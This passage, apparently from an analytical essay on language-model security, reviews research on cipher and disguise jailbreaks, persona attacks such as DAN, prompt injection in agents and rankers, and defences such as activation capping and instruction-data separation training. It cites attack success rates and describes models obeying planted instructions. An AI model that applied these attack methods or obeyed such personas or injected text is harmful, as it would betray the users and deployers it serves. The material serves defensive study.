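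*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a guardrail can depend on the form of a request. Guardrails blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests disguised as a programming exercise. One of the five guardrails, LlamaGuard-3, blocked 94% of both, but it also rated harmless requests as much more suspicious when they were in the same disguise. The researchers then tried eleven disguises on 100 harmful requests, using two small models that read both images and text. With the best guardrail on one of these models, a disguise worked about 17% of the time on average, but 66% of the requests got through in at least one of the eleven disguises.

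The earlier calculation about twenty routes lacked this kind of evidence. If eleven disguises each had an independent 17% chance of working, at least one would work on 1 − 0.83¹¹, or about 87%, of requests. If they always worked on the same requests, the figure would stay at 17%. The measured 66% is closer to the first figure, so the extra routes did help the attacker. However, six of the eleven disguises hide the request in an image, which a text-only guardrail can't process. A shop could block those six by not accepting images.

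Translating each request into plain language before the guardrail checks it made most of the disguises less effective. But even with the best guardrail, 68% of the requests got through in at least one disguise. Checking the text both before and after decoding worked better, but most of the guardrails then refused 83% to 91% of the harmless requests in a test set designed to provoke mistaken refusals. They would probably refuse a much smaller share of ordinary questions.

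### A shop that needs no ciphers

The furniture shop can close some of these gaps without changing the model's abilities. Its customers have no reason to write in Base64 or a made-up alphabet, so it could reject any message that isn't ordinary text in a language it serves. A general chatbot can't do this so easily, because its users may have good reasons to ask about codes. Huang and colleagues' prompts were also 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long, far longer than a furniture customer needs, so the cap on message length that limits free-riding would stop them too. The shop also decides whether the model reasons before answering. Reasoning costs more per reply, but visitors can't switch it off through the chat window.

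Choosing a weaker model is less attractive. A model that can't read disguised requests may also struggle with customers who misspell words and mix languages. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen model rejected many more legitimate questions than the largest. And simpler attacks still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read Base64.

Still, a model may serve customers well without being able to read ciphers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models, scored only 0.19 on the Caesar cipher, yet it could presumably have answered questions about furniture. If developers could remove the ability to read ciphers without harming other abilities, the shop would probably lose nothing. But the shop does need a model that understands indirect language. A customer who writes that her armchair "has given up on life" expects the assistant to understand that it broke, and a harmful request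 that replaces suspicious words with gentler ones relies on much the same skill. The shop can't remove that skill or filter out everyone who uses it, so its protection against such requests depends on how reliably the model refuses them when the wording is unfamiliar.

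## Role-play, personas and storytelling

A visitor who wants a phishing page from the furniture shop's assistant can ask it to play a con artist who explains his trade, instead of writing the request in code. The shop also gives the model a part to play when it uses the system prompt to tell the model that it is a furniture assistant, so role-play isn't entirely a surplus ability, even though the shop has no use for con artists.

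### Characters, stories and drift

In a persona attack, the attacker assigns the model a character who would plausibly answer a harmful request. This is a competing-objectives attack, because staying in character conflicts with refusing.

A visitor can nest a harmful request in a story without asking the model to take on a persona. The model remains a writing assistant, and the harmful material appears as something a character says or does. For example, the visitor might ask for a scene in which a criminal drafts an email to a bank's customers, and that email would work just as well outside the story.

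Even without an assigned character, a model can drift over a long conversation, gradually ceasing to behave as its developer or deployer intended. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention decay, in which the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

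Attackers can combine these methods. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports that adding role-play to the last turn of a longer dialogue made harmful answers more common in early GPT and Claude models, although role-play alone didn't jailbreak them.

### The prompts people shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that appeared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. In the earliest large group of jailbreaks, users told ChatGPT to become DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of OpenAI's rules. In other groups, they created a second character who contradicted the first one's polite answers, set up a fictional world, or demanded answers in the form of a narrative.

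Shen and colleagues call role-play a common strategy but don't count how many prompts used it. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that 97% of 78 prompts from one jailbreak website used some form of pretending. Their category is wider than playing a character, since it includes posing as a researcher running an experiment. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) also lists role-play among the most common types of jailbreak prompt.

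Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the eleven largest families, combining each with 390 forbidden questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered about 69% of the time. Without a jailbreak, they still answered 41% and 44% of the questions, some of which only asked for things like legal or financial advice. The prompts made much more difference on questions about illegal activity, where they raised GPT-3.5's rate from 5% to 52%. These averages cover every type of prompt, so they don't show how well role-play worked by itself.

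The average success rate fell to 10% on the version of GPT-3.5 released in November 2023. That version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the old prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised those prompts. Putting typing errors into 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%, so the safeguard probably reacted more to familiar wording than to role-play. A filter for role-play would have been hard to build because most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts for role-playing games.

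### Personas made to fit the request

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent characters suited to each of 43 kinds of harm, such as an "aggressive propagandist" for disinformation, rather than using one character for every purpose, as with DAN. With these personas, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 36% for the open model Vicuna-33B and from 1.4% to 61% for Claude 2. The true rates were probably higher, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample that people had labelled.

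However, some of the questions were very mild. One asked the model to describe the roles of men and women in society, which no model needs to refuse. A model playing a bigot gives a sexist answer, but the harm comes from the character rather than the question. That is a different failure from giving dangerous instructions that the model would normally withhold. Shah and colleagues also got such instructions, including some for making drugs, when a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation.

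A persona can also stop a model from refusing without making it give many more harmful answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. A program repeatedly blended and reworded them, keeping those that drew the fewest refusals. After 40 rounds, the best persona cut GPT-4o's refusals of 520 harmful requests from 99% to 1%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4% because the model mostly gave evasive answers. The persona had a larger effect when combined with persuasive rewording of the requests, which got harmful answers to 55% of them on its own and 71% with the persona.

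Studies that count only refusals are hard to interpret. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that asking for hateful text through a persona cut refusals from 96% to 30% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 88% for Claude 3 Haiku. The study detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the answers it didn't count as refusals may have been evasions.

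### Whether role-play still works

Stock role-play characters such as DAN now hardly work on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study of Anthropic's models that also tested ciphers, included a DAN-style role-play among its six ready-made disguises. It reports only their combined results, but these put an upper limit on how often the role-play worked. Each disguise was tried 7,826 times on each model. Even if role-play had caused all 80 successes on Claude Opus 4.8, it would have worked only about 1% of the time. The same calculation for Claude Fable 5, with 17 successes, gives about 0.2%.

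Frames written for a particular request are more effective. In Franco's persuasion attack, another model rewrote each request once, using methods such as appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical situations. This attack worked much better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where persuasion and an automated search for better prompts together succeeded in 46% of attempts. Franco thinks Fable 5.1 complies when a request comes with a plausible professional reason, such as studying coercion or writing a violent scene for a novel. The study doesn't separate fiction from the other reasons, so it can't show how much of the problem is due to storytelling.

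Franco also read a sample of the successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, but then supplied the harmful material. Counting refusal phrases can therefore overstate or understate how often attacks succeed.

Open models are much easier to attack with personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran 1,100 persona attacks from Shah and colleagues' collection on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65% and 89% of the attacks drew harmful answers, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. None of the three was a leading model in 2026, but a shop that wanted to run its own assistant cheaply might well choose one like them.

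### What changes inside the model

Lu and colleagues also had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including lawyers, ghosts and demons, and averaged its internal states over each character's answers. This gave every character a position in the model's internal space. In all three models, the main difference between positions ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the ordinary assistant's average position minus the average position of the characters.

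They then tested whether Qwen gives more harmful answers after moving further from the assistant end. Qwen played a character and answered a harmless question in the first turn, then received one of 440 harmful questions in the second. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring those figures suggests that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The choice of character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

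To hold a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping. Let *h* be the model's internal state at some layer, *v* the axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* the lowest position allowed. The method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis. If the position is 2 and the limit is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and moves the state to 5. If the position is already above 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

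They applied this cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set *τ* at about the position of a typical assistant answer. Harmful answers to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, while scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence didn't fall. But the attacks had worked so often without the cap that roughly a quarter to a third of them would still get through. None of the four ability tests measured acting or fiction, where a loss seems most likely. In one example, the capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker who deals in inside information, but it either refused to answer the user's questions or suggested legal alternatives. The shop couldn't add such a cap to a model it rents from a developer, because the cap requires access to the model's internals.

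### Drift in both directions

When Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Drift may therefore be more a reaction to what the user has just written than the slow slide its name suggests.

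Persona drift can also help the defender. In one conversation, Qwen began as the inside-information broker without any capping, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the assistant end. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but in half of the runs it then refused one about getting a fake passport.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found the same return to the default on a larger scale. They had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At first, the models answered more harmful requests when playing a character than when not. As the conversations went on, the models drifted out of character and refusals rose towards the normal level. They drifted faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when users interviewed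 the character. Larger models stayed in character better but still drifted.

If a furniture assistant's role fades in the same way, a long conversation could turn it back into a general assistant, which refuses phishing requests but writes Python for anyone. This is only a guess, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas such as vampires and queens, but no business roles. The cap on messages that limits free-riding would also keep most conversations too short for the problem to arise.

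### Whether better actors are easier to jailbreak

If skill at role-play makes a model vulnerable, models that role-play badly should be safer. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 characters, from heroes to villains. The average score for staying true to the character fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains. A high rank on a public chat leaderboard didn't predict how well a model played villains. One version of Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on the leaderboard but came 14th of 18 at playing villains, often replacing subtle manipulation with shouting. Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weakness at villains to safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

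They also didn't test jailbreaks, but Bisconti and colleagues tested their harmful poems on several of the same models. Claude Opus 4.1 played villains poorly and resisted most of the poems. Qwen3 Max ranked last at playing villains, yet most of the poems worked on it. The comparison is rough because a poem isn't a persona attack, but it gives little reason to think that playing villains badly protects a model.

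Training a model to role-play tests more directly whether that ability makes it easier to exploit. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B to play each of 95 characters. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 75%, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, a killer from horror films, refused 24% of the requests, while the one trained as Queen Catherine refused 94%.

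The researchers then trained three models on ten of the characters and added five jailbreak methods to the tests. They also tried a safer form of training, which looks for examples likely to weaken refusals for a particular character and keeps the model's behaviour on those examples close to the original. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, averaged over the ten characters:

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | Safer role-play training |
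|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain harmful requests | 98 | 76 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B | Jailbreaks | 79 | 46 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain harmful requests | 99 | 88 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks | 46 | 47 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain harmful requests | 99 | 93 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreaks | 30 | 36 | 39 |

Ordinary role-play training made Llama, Qwen and Gemma worse at refusing plain harmful requests, but only Llama became easier to jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training damaged the models' ability to read ciphers and code, which two of the five jailbreaks depend on. If so, Qwen and Gemma became slightly harder to jailbreak because they lost an ability, as people who worry about unused abilities would predict. The safer training method preserved most of the refusals, and the models played their characters about as well, so better role-play doesn't have to make a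 model more willing to help with crimes.

### The shop's own prompt is a persona

Removing the model's ability to take on a role from a written description would also stop the shop's system prompt from making it a furniture assistant. Zhang and colleagues point out that even "You are a helpful assistant" is a persona prompt. The default assistant may be a character too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training text. Lu and colleagues' results fit this view. When they applied the Assistant Axis to versions of Gemma and Llama that had no instruction tuning, the models more often described themselves as helpful humans, such as therapists and consultants.

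Developers could respond by training the role into the weights, so that the shop no longer needs a prompt to assign it. Zhao and colleagues' results are the closest evidence, and they suggest that this can weaken refusals unless the developer takes care. The researchers trained only fictional or famous characters into models of at most 9 billion parameters. A polite shop assistant is much more like Queen Catherine than Freddy Krueger, so the damage might well be small. But fine-tuning mostly leaves old abilities in place, and a visitor could still ask the trained furniture assistant to play a con artist. One of the five jailbreaks in the study assigns a rival character, but the main results average it with the other four.

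Another option is to let only the deployer assign roles. This fits OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks the shop above the customer. None of these studies tested a model trained to ignore role assignments from users. Shah and colleagues put their personas in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna, where a customer normally can't write, so those results are little help in judging what the shop's customers could do. Claude 2 had no system prompt, so its personas went into an ordinary user message, and it had the highest rate of harmful answers. The models differ in other ways, but a persona in a user's message was clearly enough to get harmful answers at the time.

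Even a perfect rule of this kind would have gaps. In the flawed website plugins that Kaya and colleagues found, a visitor could forge instructions from the site's owner. A visitor who only wants a phishing page could also pay for direct access to the same model and write his own system prompt, though this would no longer involve the shop. The rule also wouldn't cover a customer who asks for a crime scene in a novel, because that request doesn't assign the model a role. The shop would do better to add a rule against all fiction and role-play, since its customers need neither. This broader rule would still depend on the model recognising such requests when visitors disguise them as furniture questions.

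Role-play in general therefore looks like part of following instructions rather than a separate skill that a developer could remove. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the models they tested followed general instructions less well in character than out of it, as if the two abilities were competing. The loss could instead come from the extra instruction that a model in character must satisfy with every answer, and it was smaller in larger models.

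The range of characters a model can play does seem to be separable from its other abilities. Yi and colleagues' results show that a model can be very good at conversation and poor at playing villains, and capping made harmful characters less harmful without reducing scores for following instructions. The shop needs only a small part of the range. Models usually take on roles such as lawyer or researcher while still describing themselves as AI assistants, and a furniture assistant is presumably just as close to the default. Keeping a model within that part of the range would probably stop many persona attacks, but it might do little against requests nested in stories. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a model that was helping someone write mostly stayed near the assistant end of the axis, where a cap changes very little.

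## Injected instructions and model capability

The planted bookcase review contains an instruction for the furniture shop's assistant to put some order details into a link. The assistant routinely handles both, so the attacker doesn't need a cipher or elaborate deception. Refusal training may be little help because the request doesn't look especially harmful. It is wrong only because a stranger wrote it, so the model has to keep track of whose instructions it should follow.

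More capable models might do this better or worse. To find out, researchers have mostly compared larger models with smaller ones, or models that score high on a benchmark with models that score low.

### Abler models that obey the wrong person

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models that had no special protection against injection. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the three at following instructions, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark they compared. They lacked the computing power to train models of several sizes with the same method and data, as they would have preferred, so they assumed that Meta had trained its Llama models in similar ways. This assumption matters because Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are the same size, so any difference between them comes from training.

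They then gave the models defensive training. Each example pairs an instruction with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and hides an unrelated question in the data. The model learns to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the hidden question. This training lowered the attacks' success rate for all three Llama models.

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B and three other models on two tests, SEP and AgentDojo. SEP puts a harmless request in the data of an ordinary task, and an attack succeeds if any of six versions works. In AgentDojo, the model is an agent with tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wanted.

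| Model | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed, undefended (%) | SEP attacks, undefended / defended (%) | AgentDojo attacks, undefended / defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 97 / 6 | 3 / 1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 57 | 96 / 5 | 5 / 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60 | 100 / 4 | 15 / 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90 | 99 / 6 | 27 / 2 |

Without a defence, all four models obeyed nearly all the planted requests in SEP, regardless of their ability. They differed much more in AgentDojo, where the models that completed more ordinary tasks also carried out more attacks. Part of that pattern may come from weak agents that start the attacker's task but fail to finish it.

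Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied a narrower job, choosing which document best answers a search query. The furniture shop might use such a ranker to decide which products a customer sees first. The researchers let each model choose between two documents, planted an instruction in the one it had rejected, and counted a success if the model changed its mind. One attack told the model outright to choose that document, while the other redefined what made a document relevant. These are the success rates when the instruction came at the end of the document:

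| Model | Told to choose the document (%) | Given a new standard of relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 16 | 4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61 | 38 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 96 | 92 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99 | 71 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100 | 75 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 | 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96 | 95 |

Larger models were mostly more vulnerable, though this pattern was much clearer in Gemma than in Qwen. The smallest Qwen model followed the direct instruction almost every time. The smallest Gemma model resisted it but was also useless as a ranker, since it often failed to give a valid answer and its rankings were worse than those of an ordinary keyword search.

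However, a model can be good at ranking without being easy to hijack. Yin and colleagues also tested two Flan-T5 models, which use an older design where one part of the model reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. The attacks worked on them only about 3% of the time. Without attacks, the larger one ranked documents better than Qwen3 1.7B and nearly as well as Qwen3 32B. The researchers think the design explains why the attacks rarely worked, but Flan-T5's training also differed from that of the newer models. Neither Flan-T5 model could do a version of the task that required a complete ordered list.

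### Where size and skill explain little

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran 480 prompts through five sizes of Qwen-2.5. Attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and about 37% of the time on the next two sizes. The rate rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and fell to 42.5% at 14 billion.

That last drop is weak evidence against a link with size. With 480 prompts per model, a gap of 4.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The researchers also ran the largest model in a compressed form to fit it on their hardware. Llama-3.1-8B is a more telling comparison. It is almost the same size as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and did just as well on ordinary tasks, but attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time.

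*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computing jobs, such as debugging and deploying software, with attackers' instructions planted in the files and program output the models had to read. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary step in the job and carried it out. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

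In this test, the larger Llama and Gemma models were safer than the smaller ones. With Qwen, the attack success rate rose from 10.4% at 4 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion, although the 4-billion model was also from a newer generation. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, was −0.28, which means the scores account for about 8% of the variation in attack success. This is only a rough guide because the chart of the relationship leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study.

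Two public competitions used human attackers, who adapt to what they see. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, so a shop's model may be at more risk from the reviews it reads than from customers' messages. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on benchmarks, but it wasn't proportionally harder to attack. Attacks succeeded at very different rates on o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models had similar abilities.

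*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition that covered only indirect attacks. An attacker also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. The 464 participants' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for models on sale at the end of 2026.

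In the competition, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science exam was −0.31, which would mean that more capable models are slightly safer. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, so capability could give substantial protection or do slight harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the exam, yet attacks succeeded on them at rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model was the safest, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku.

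### Comparing the rates fairly

The attackers' goals and the judging differed between the two competitions, so their success rates for indirect attacks, 27.1% in the first and 8.5% or less in the second within a year, can't be compared directly. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch. The second competition used new scenarios and also required the attack to stay hidden, so its rates would probably have been lower even if the models hadn't improved.

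The number of tries can also hide or exaggerate differences between models. The organisers of the 2025 competition ran 4,700 of its best attacks on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours when each was tested with one attack, and most models failed on nearly all of them with ten. Choosing the most robust of these models would therefore give a shop some extra protection against a casual attacker, but very little against a persistent one.

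Comparisons within one of these studies are usually more reliable. Chen and colleagues gave each model in a benchmark the same attacks, and on SEP they checked for a word that would appear only if the model had followed the injected instruction. Their finding about the three Llama models is therefore fairly solid as a measurement, though the reason for it is uncertain.

The 2026 competition is harder to interpret because participants chose which models to attack, though the models' names were hidden and most models had a similar number of attackers. The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. These worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The rerun probably exaggerates the gap, because most of the attacks had first succeeded on weaker models, and such attacks rarely work on stronger ones. The 44 attacks that had broken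 Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and decide whether the agent had been compromised. They also ran automatic checks for traces such as an altered file. GPT-5.4's rate of compromise was 12.6% according to the language model and 19.6% according to the automatic checks. The higher figure halves its advantage over GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate according to the language model, at 3.2%, but only because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. Its rate was 11.4% according to the automatic checks.

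The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. The researchers took attacks that had worked in their own simple setup and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22% still worked. The ranking of the models didn't reliably carry over either. A furniture shop's assistant would differ from all these setups, so a published ranking is a weak guide to which model the shop should rent.

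Even the fairest of these comparisons can't settle whether unused abilities make injection easier, because the models differ in size or capability level but hardly in the range of their abilities.

### When attackers have good models too

All the comparisons so far hold the attacker roughly fixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also varies the attacker. The researchers removed the attacking models' own refusals, then used them to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. The attacks were jailbreaks rather than injections, so the results apply more directly to the phishing site than to the bookcase review. Each attacker tried four methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the best method's success rate for each pair.

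Better attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was abler than the attacker. To describe this, the researchers measured both models by their MMLU-Pro scores and stretched the scale with the function logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. The capability gap is then

*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the typical fitted curve for the success rate is

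logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

If the attacker and target both score 62%, about the level of the best attacker in the study, the gap is zero and the curve predicts success on 31% of requests. If the target's developer replaces it with a model that scores 85%, the gap becomes −1.25 and the predicted success rate falls to 5%. In the most lopsided pairings, with gaps below −3.5, no attacker succeeded on more than 20% of requests.

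The advantage disappears if the attacker also upgrades. With both models at 85%, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is again 31%. If a shop kept its 62% model while attackers moved to one at 85%, the predicted success rate would be 80%. On this account, an assistant can become easier to exploit even if it doesn't change. Panfilov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the release of stronger open models. They also predict that unaided human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

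The curve is better evidence about attackers than about targets. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, so the slope of 1.73 comes from changing the attacker while the target stays the same. Using it to predict the effect of improving the target means assuming that the target's ability has an equal and opposite effect. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted the results for leading closed models fairly well, which gives that assumption some support. But newer and more capable models have usually had more safety training too, and exam scores can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of ability.

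All three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama-3-8B, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues point to unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

### More time to reason

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers cut the reasoning off at a fixed length, or prompted the model to continue if it stopped too soon. When they raised that length from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the planted SEP instructions, up from about 35%.

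Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning length tested. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous, so more reasoning doesn't settle whether to refuse. In the injection test, the prompt included a clear rule against following any instructions in the data, and a model can use longer reasoning to remember and apply such a rule. A shop that gave its assistant no such rule might benefit less from longer reasoning.

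The improvement also depends on keeping the reasoning private. Wu and colleagues checked whether the attacker's instruction had influenced the reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. By that measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. For the bookcase review, this would matter mainly if the assistant could use its tools while still reasoning, since it might then send the order details before reaching a sensible conclusion.

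Results for commercial models are less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that planted SEP requests succeeded against GPT-5 53% of the time with no reasoning, 65% with a little and 53% with a lot. In a web-browsing test, the attacker diverted GPT-5 at some point in 44% of runs without reasoning and in none with it, though GPT-5 never completed the attacker's task. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

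### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Following instructions well may put undefended models at risk, and defensive training may remove most of that risk. Together, these would explain much of the disagreement. Of the four models Chen and colleagues tested in AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-27B was the easiest to hijack and also the best at ordinary tasks. Defensive training cut the success rate of attacks on it from 27% to 2%, and it still completed 88% of the ordinary tasks. This drop is much larger than most of the differences between model sizes. Companies protect their models to different degrees, so when commercial models are compared by exam score, differences in how easily they are hijacked may mostly reflect which company trained them.

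Leading commercial models can resist injected instructions well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 20.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 0.2% on GPT-5, but on SEP the rate rose from 37.4% for GPT-4o to 52.6% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap, with rates of 2.3% in AgentDojo and 74.6% on SEP. A company may reasonably care more about an agent that sends money to a stranger than about one that answers a stray trivia question. Chen and colleagues treat these results only as reference points, because each company's service may include hidden filters, in which case the rates describe the whole service rather than the model.

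Undefended models seem to have the information they need to tell instructions from data. Yu and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a sentence was an instruction to carry out or just data, varying the wording and punctuation so that the probe couldn't rely on them. Given one sentence of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly about 92% of the time for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but attacks worked on both models. Cao and colleagues found something similar with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

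Defensive training may teach a model to act on this distinction. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B commands as data and asked it to rewrite them more concisely. The undefended model rewrote them correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 79% for the defended model. So the undefended model was partly failing to follow the user's instructions when the data also contained instructions, and the training made it more useful as well as safer.

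The protection is far from complete. Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that uses a model's weights to search for text that will make it obey. The attack succeeded in 47% of cases against the defended Llama-3.3-70B and 21% against the defended Llama-3.1-8B. The more capable model was still easier to hijack, although two models are too few to establish a rule. A visitor to the shop couldn't run this search on a rented model, but people in the 2026 competition broke Meta's defended 70-billion-parameter model by hand. The organisers describe the open models, including this one, as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

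A shop that can't retrain its model can still use the prompt to warn it to ignore planted instructions. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings of this kind to the prompts of five models and tested them on a set of especially effective attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warnings also helped GPT-4o-mini complete more of its ordinary work, but Gemma-3-12B's completion rate fell by 17 percentage points, so the shop would need to check that its assistant could still answer customers' questions.

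## What happens when a model is made narrower

Several research groups have deliberately narrowed a model. This is a more direct test of whether unused abilities make a model easier to exploit than comparing general models. Some methods remove an ability or keep the model from learning it, some leave the ability in the model but block access to it, and others train the model to refuse.

### A summariser that never learned to take orders

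Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, blamed prompt injection on the single stream that carries instructions and data, and on instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Jatmo, short for "jack of all trades, master of one", replaces the general model with one that does a single task and receives only the data. A developer builds it in three steps:

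1. Collect a few hundred inputs for the task, such as sets of product reviews.
2. Have an instruction-tuned "teacher" model do the task on each input. This is safe even if the teacher is easy to hijack, because these inputs contain no attacks.
3. Take a base model, meaning one that has had no instruction tuning, and fine-tune it to turn each input into the teacher's output. The instruction itself never appears in this training data.

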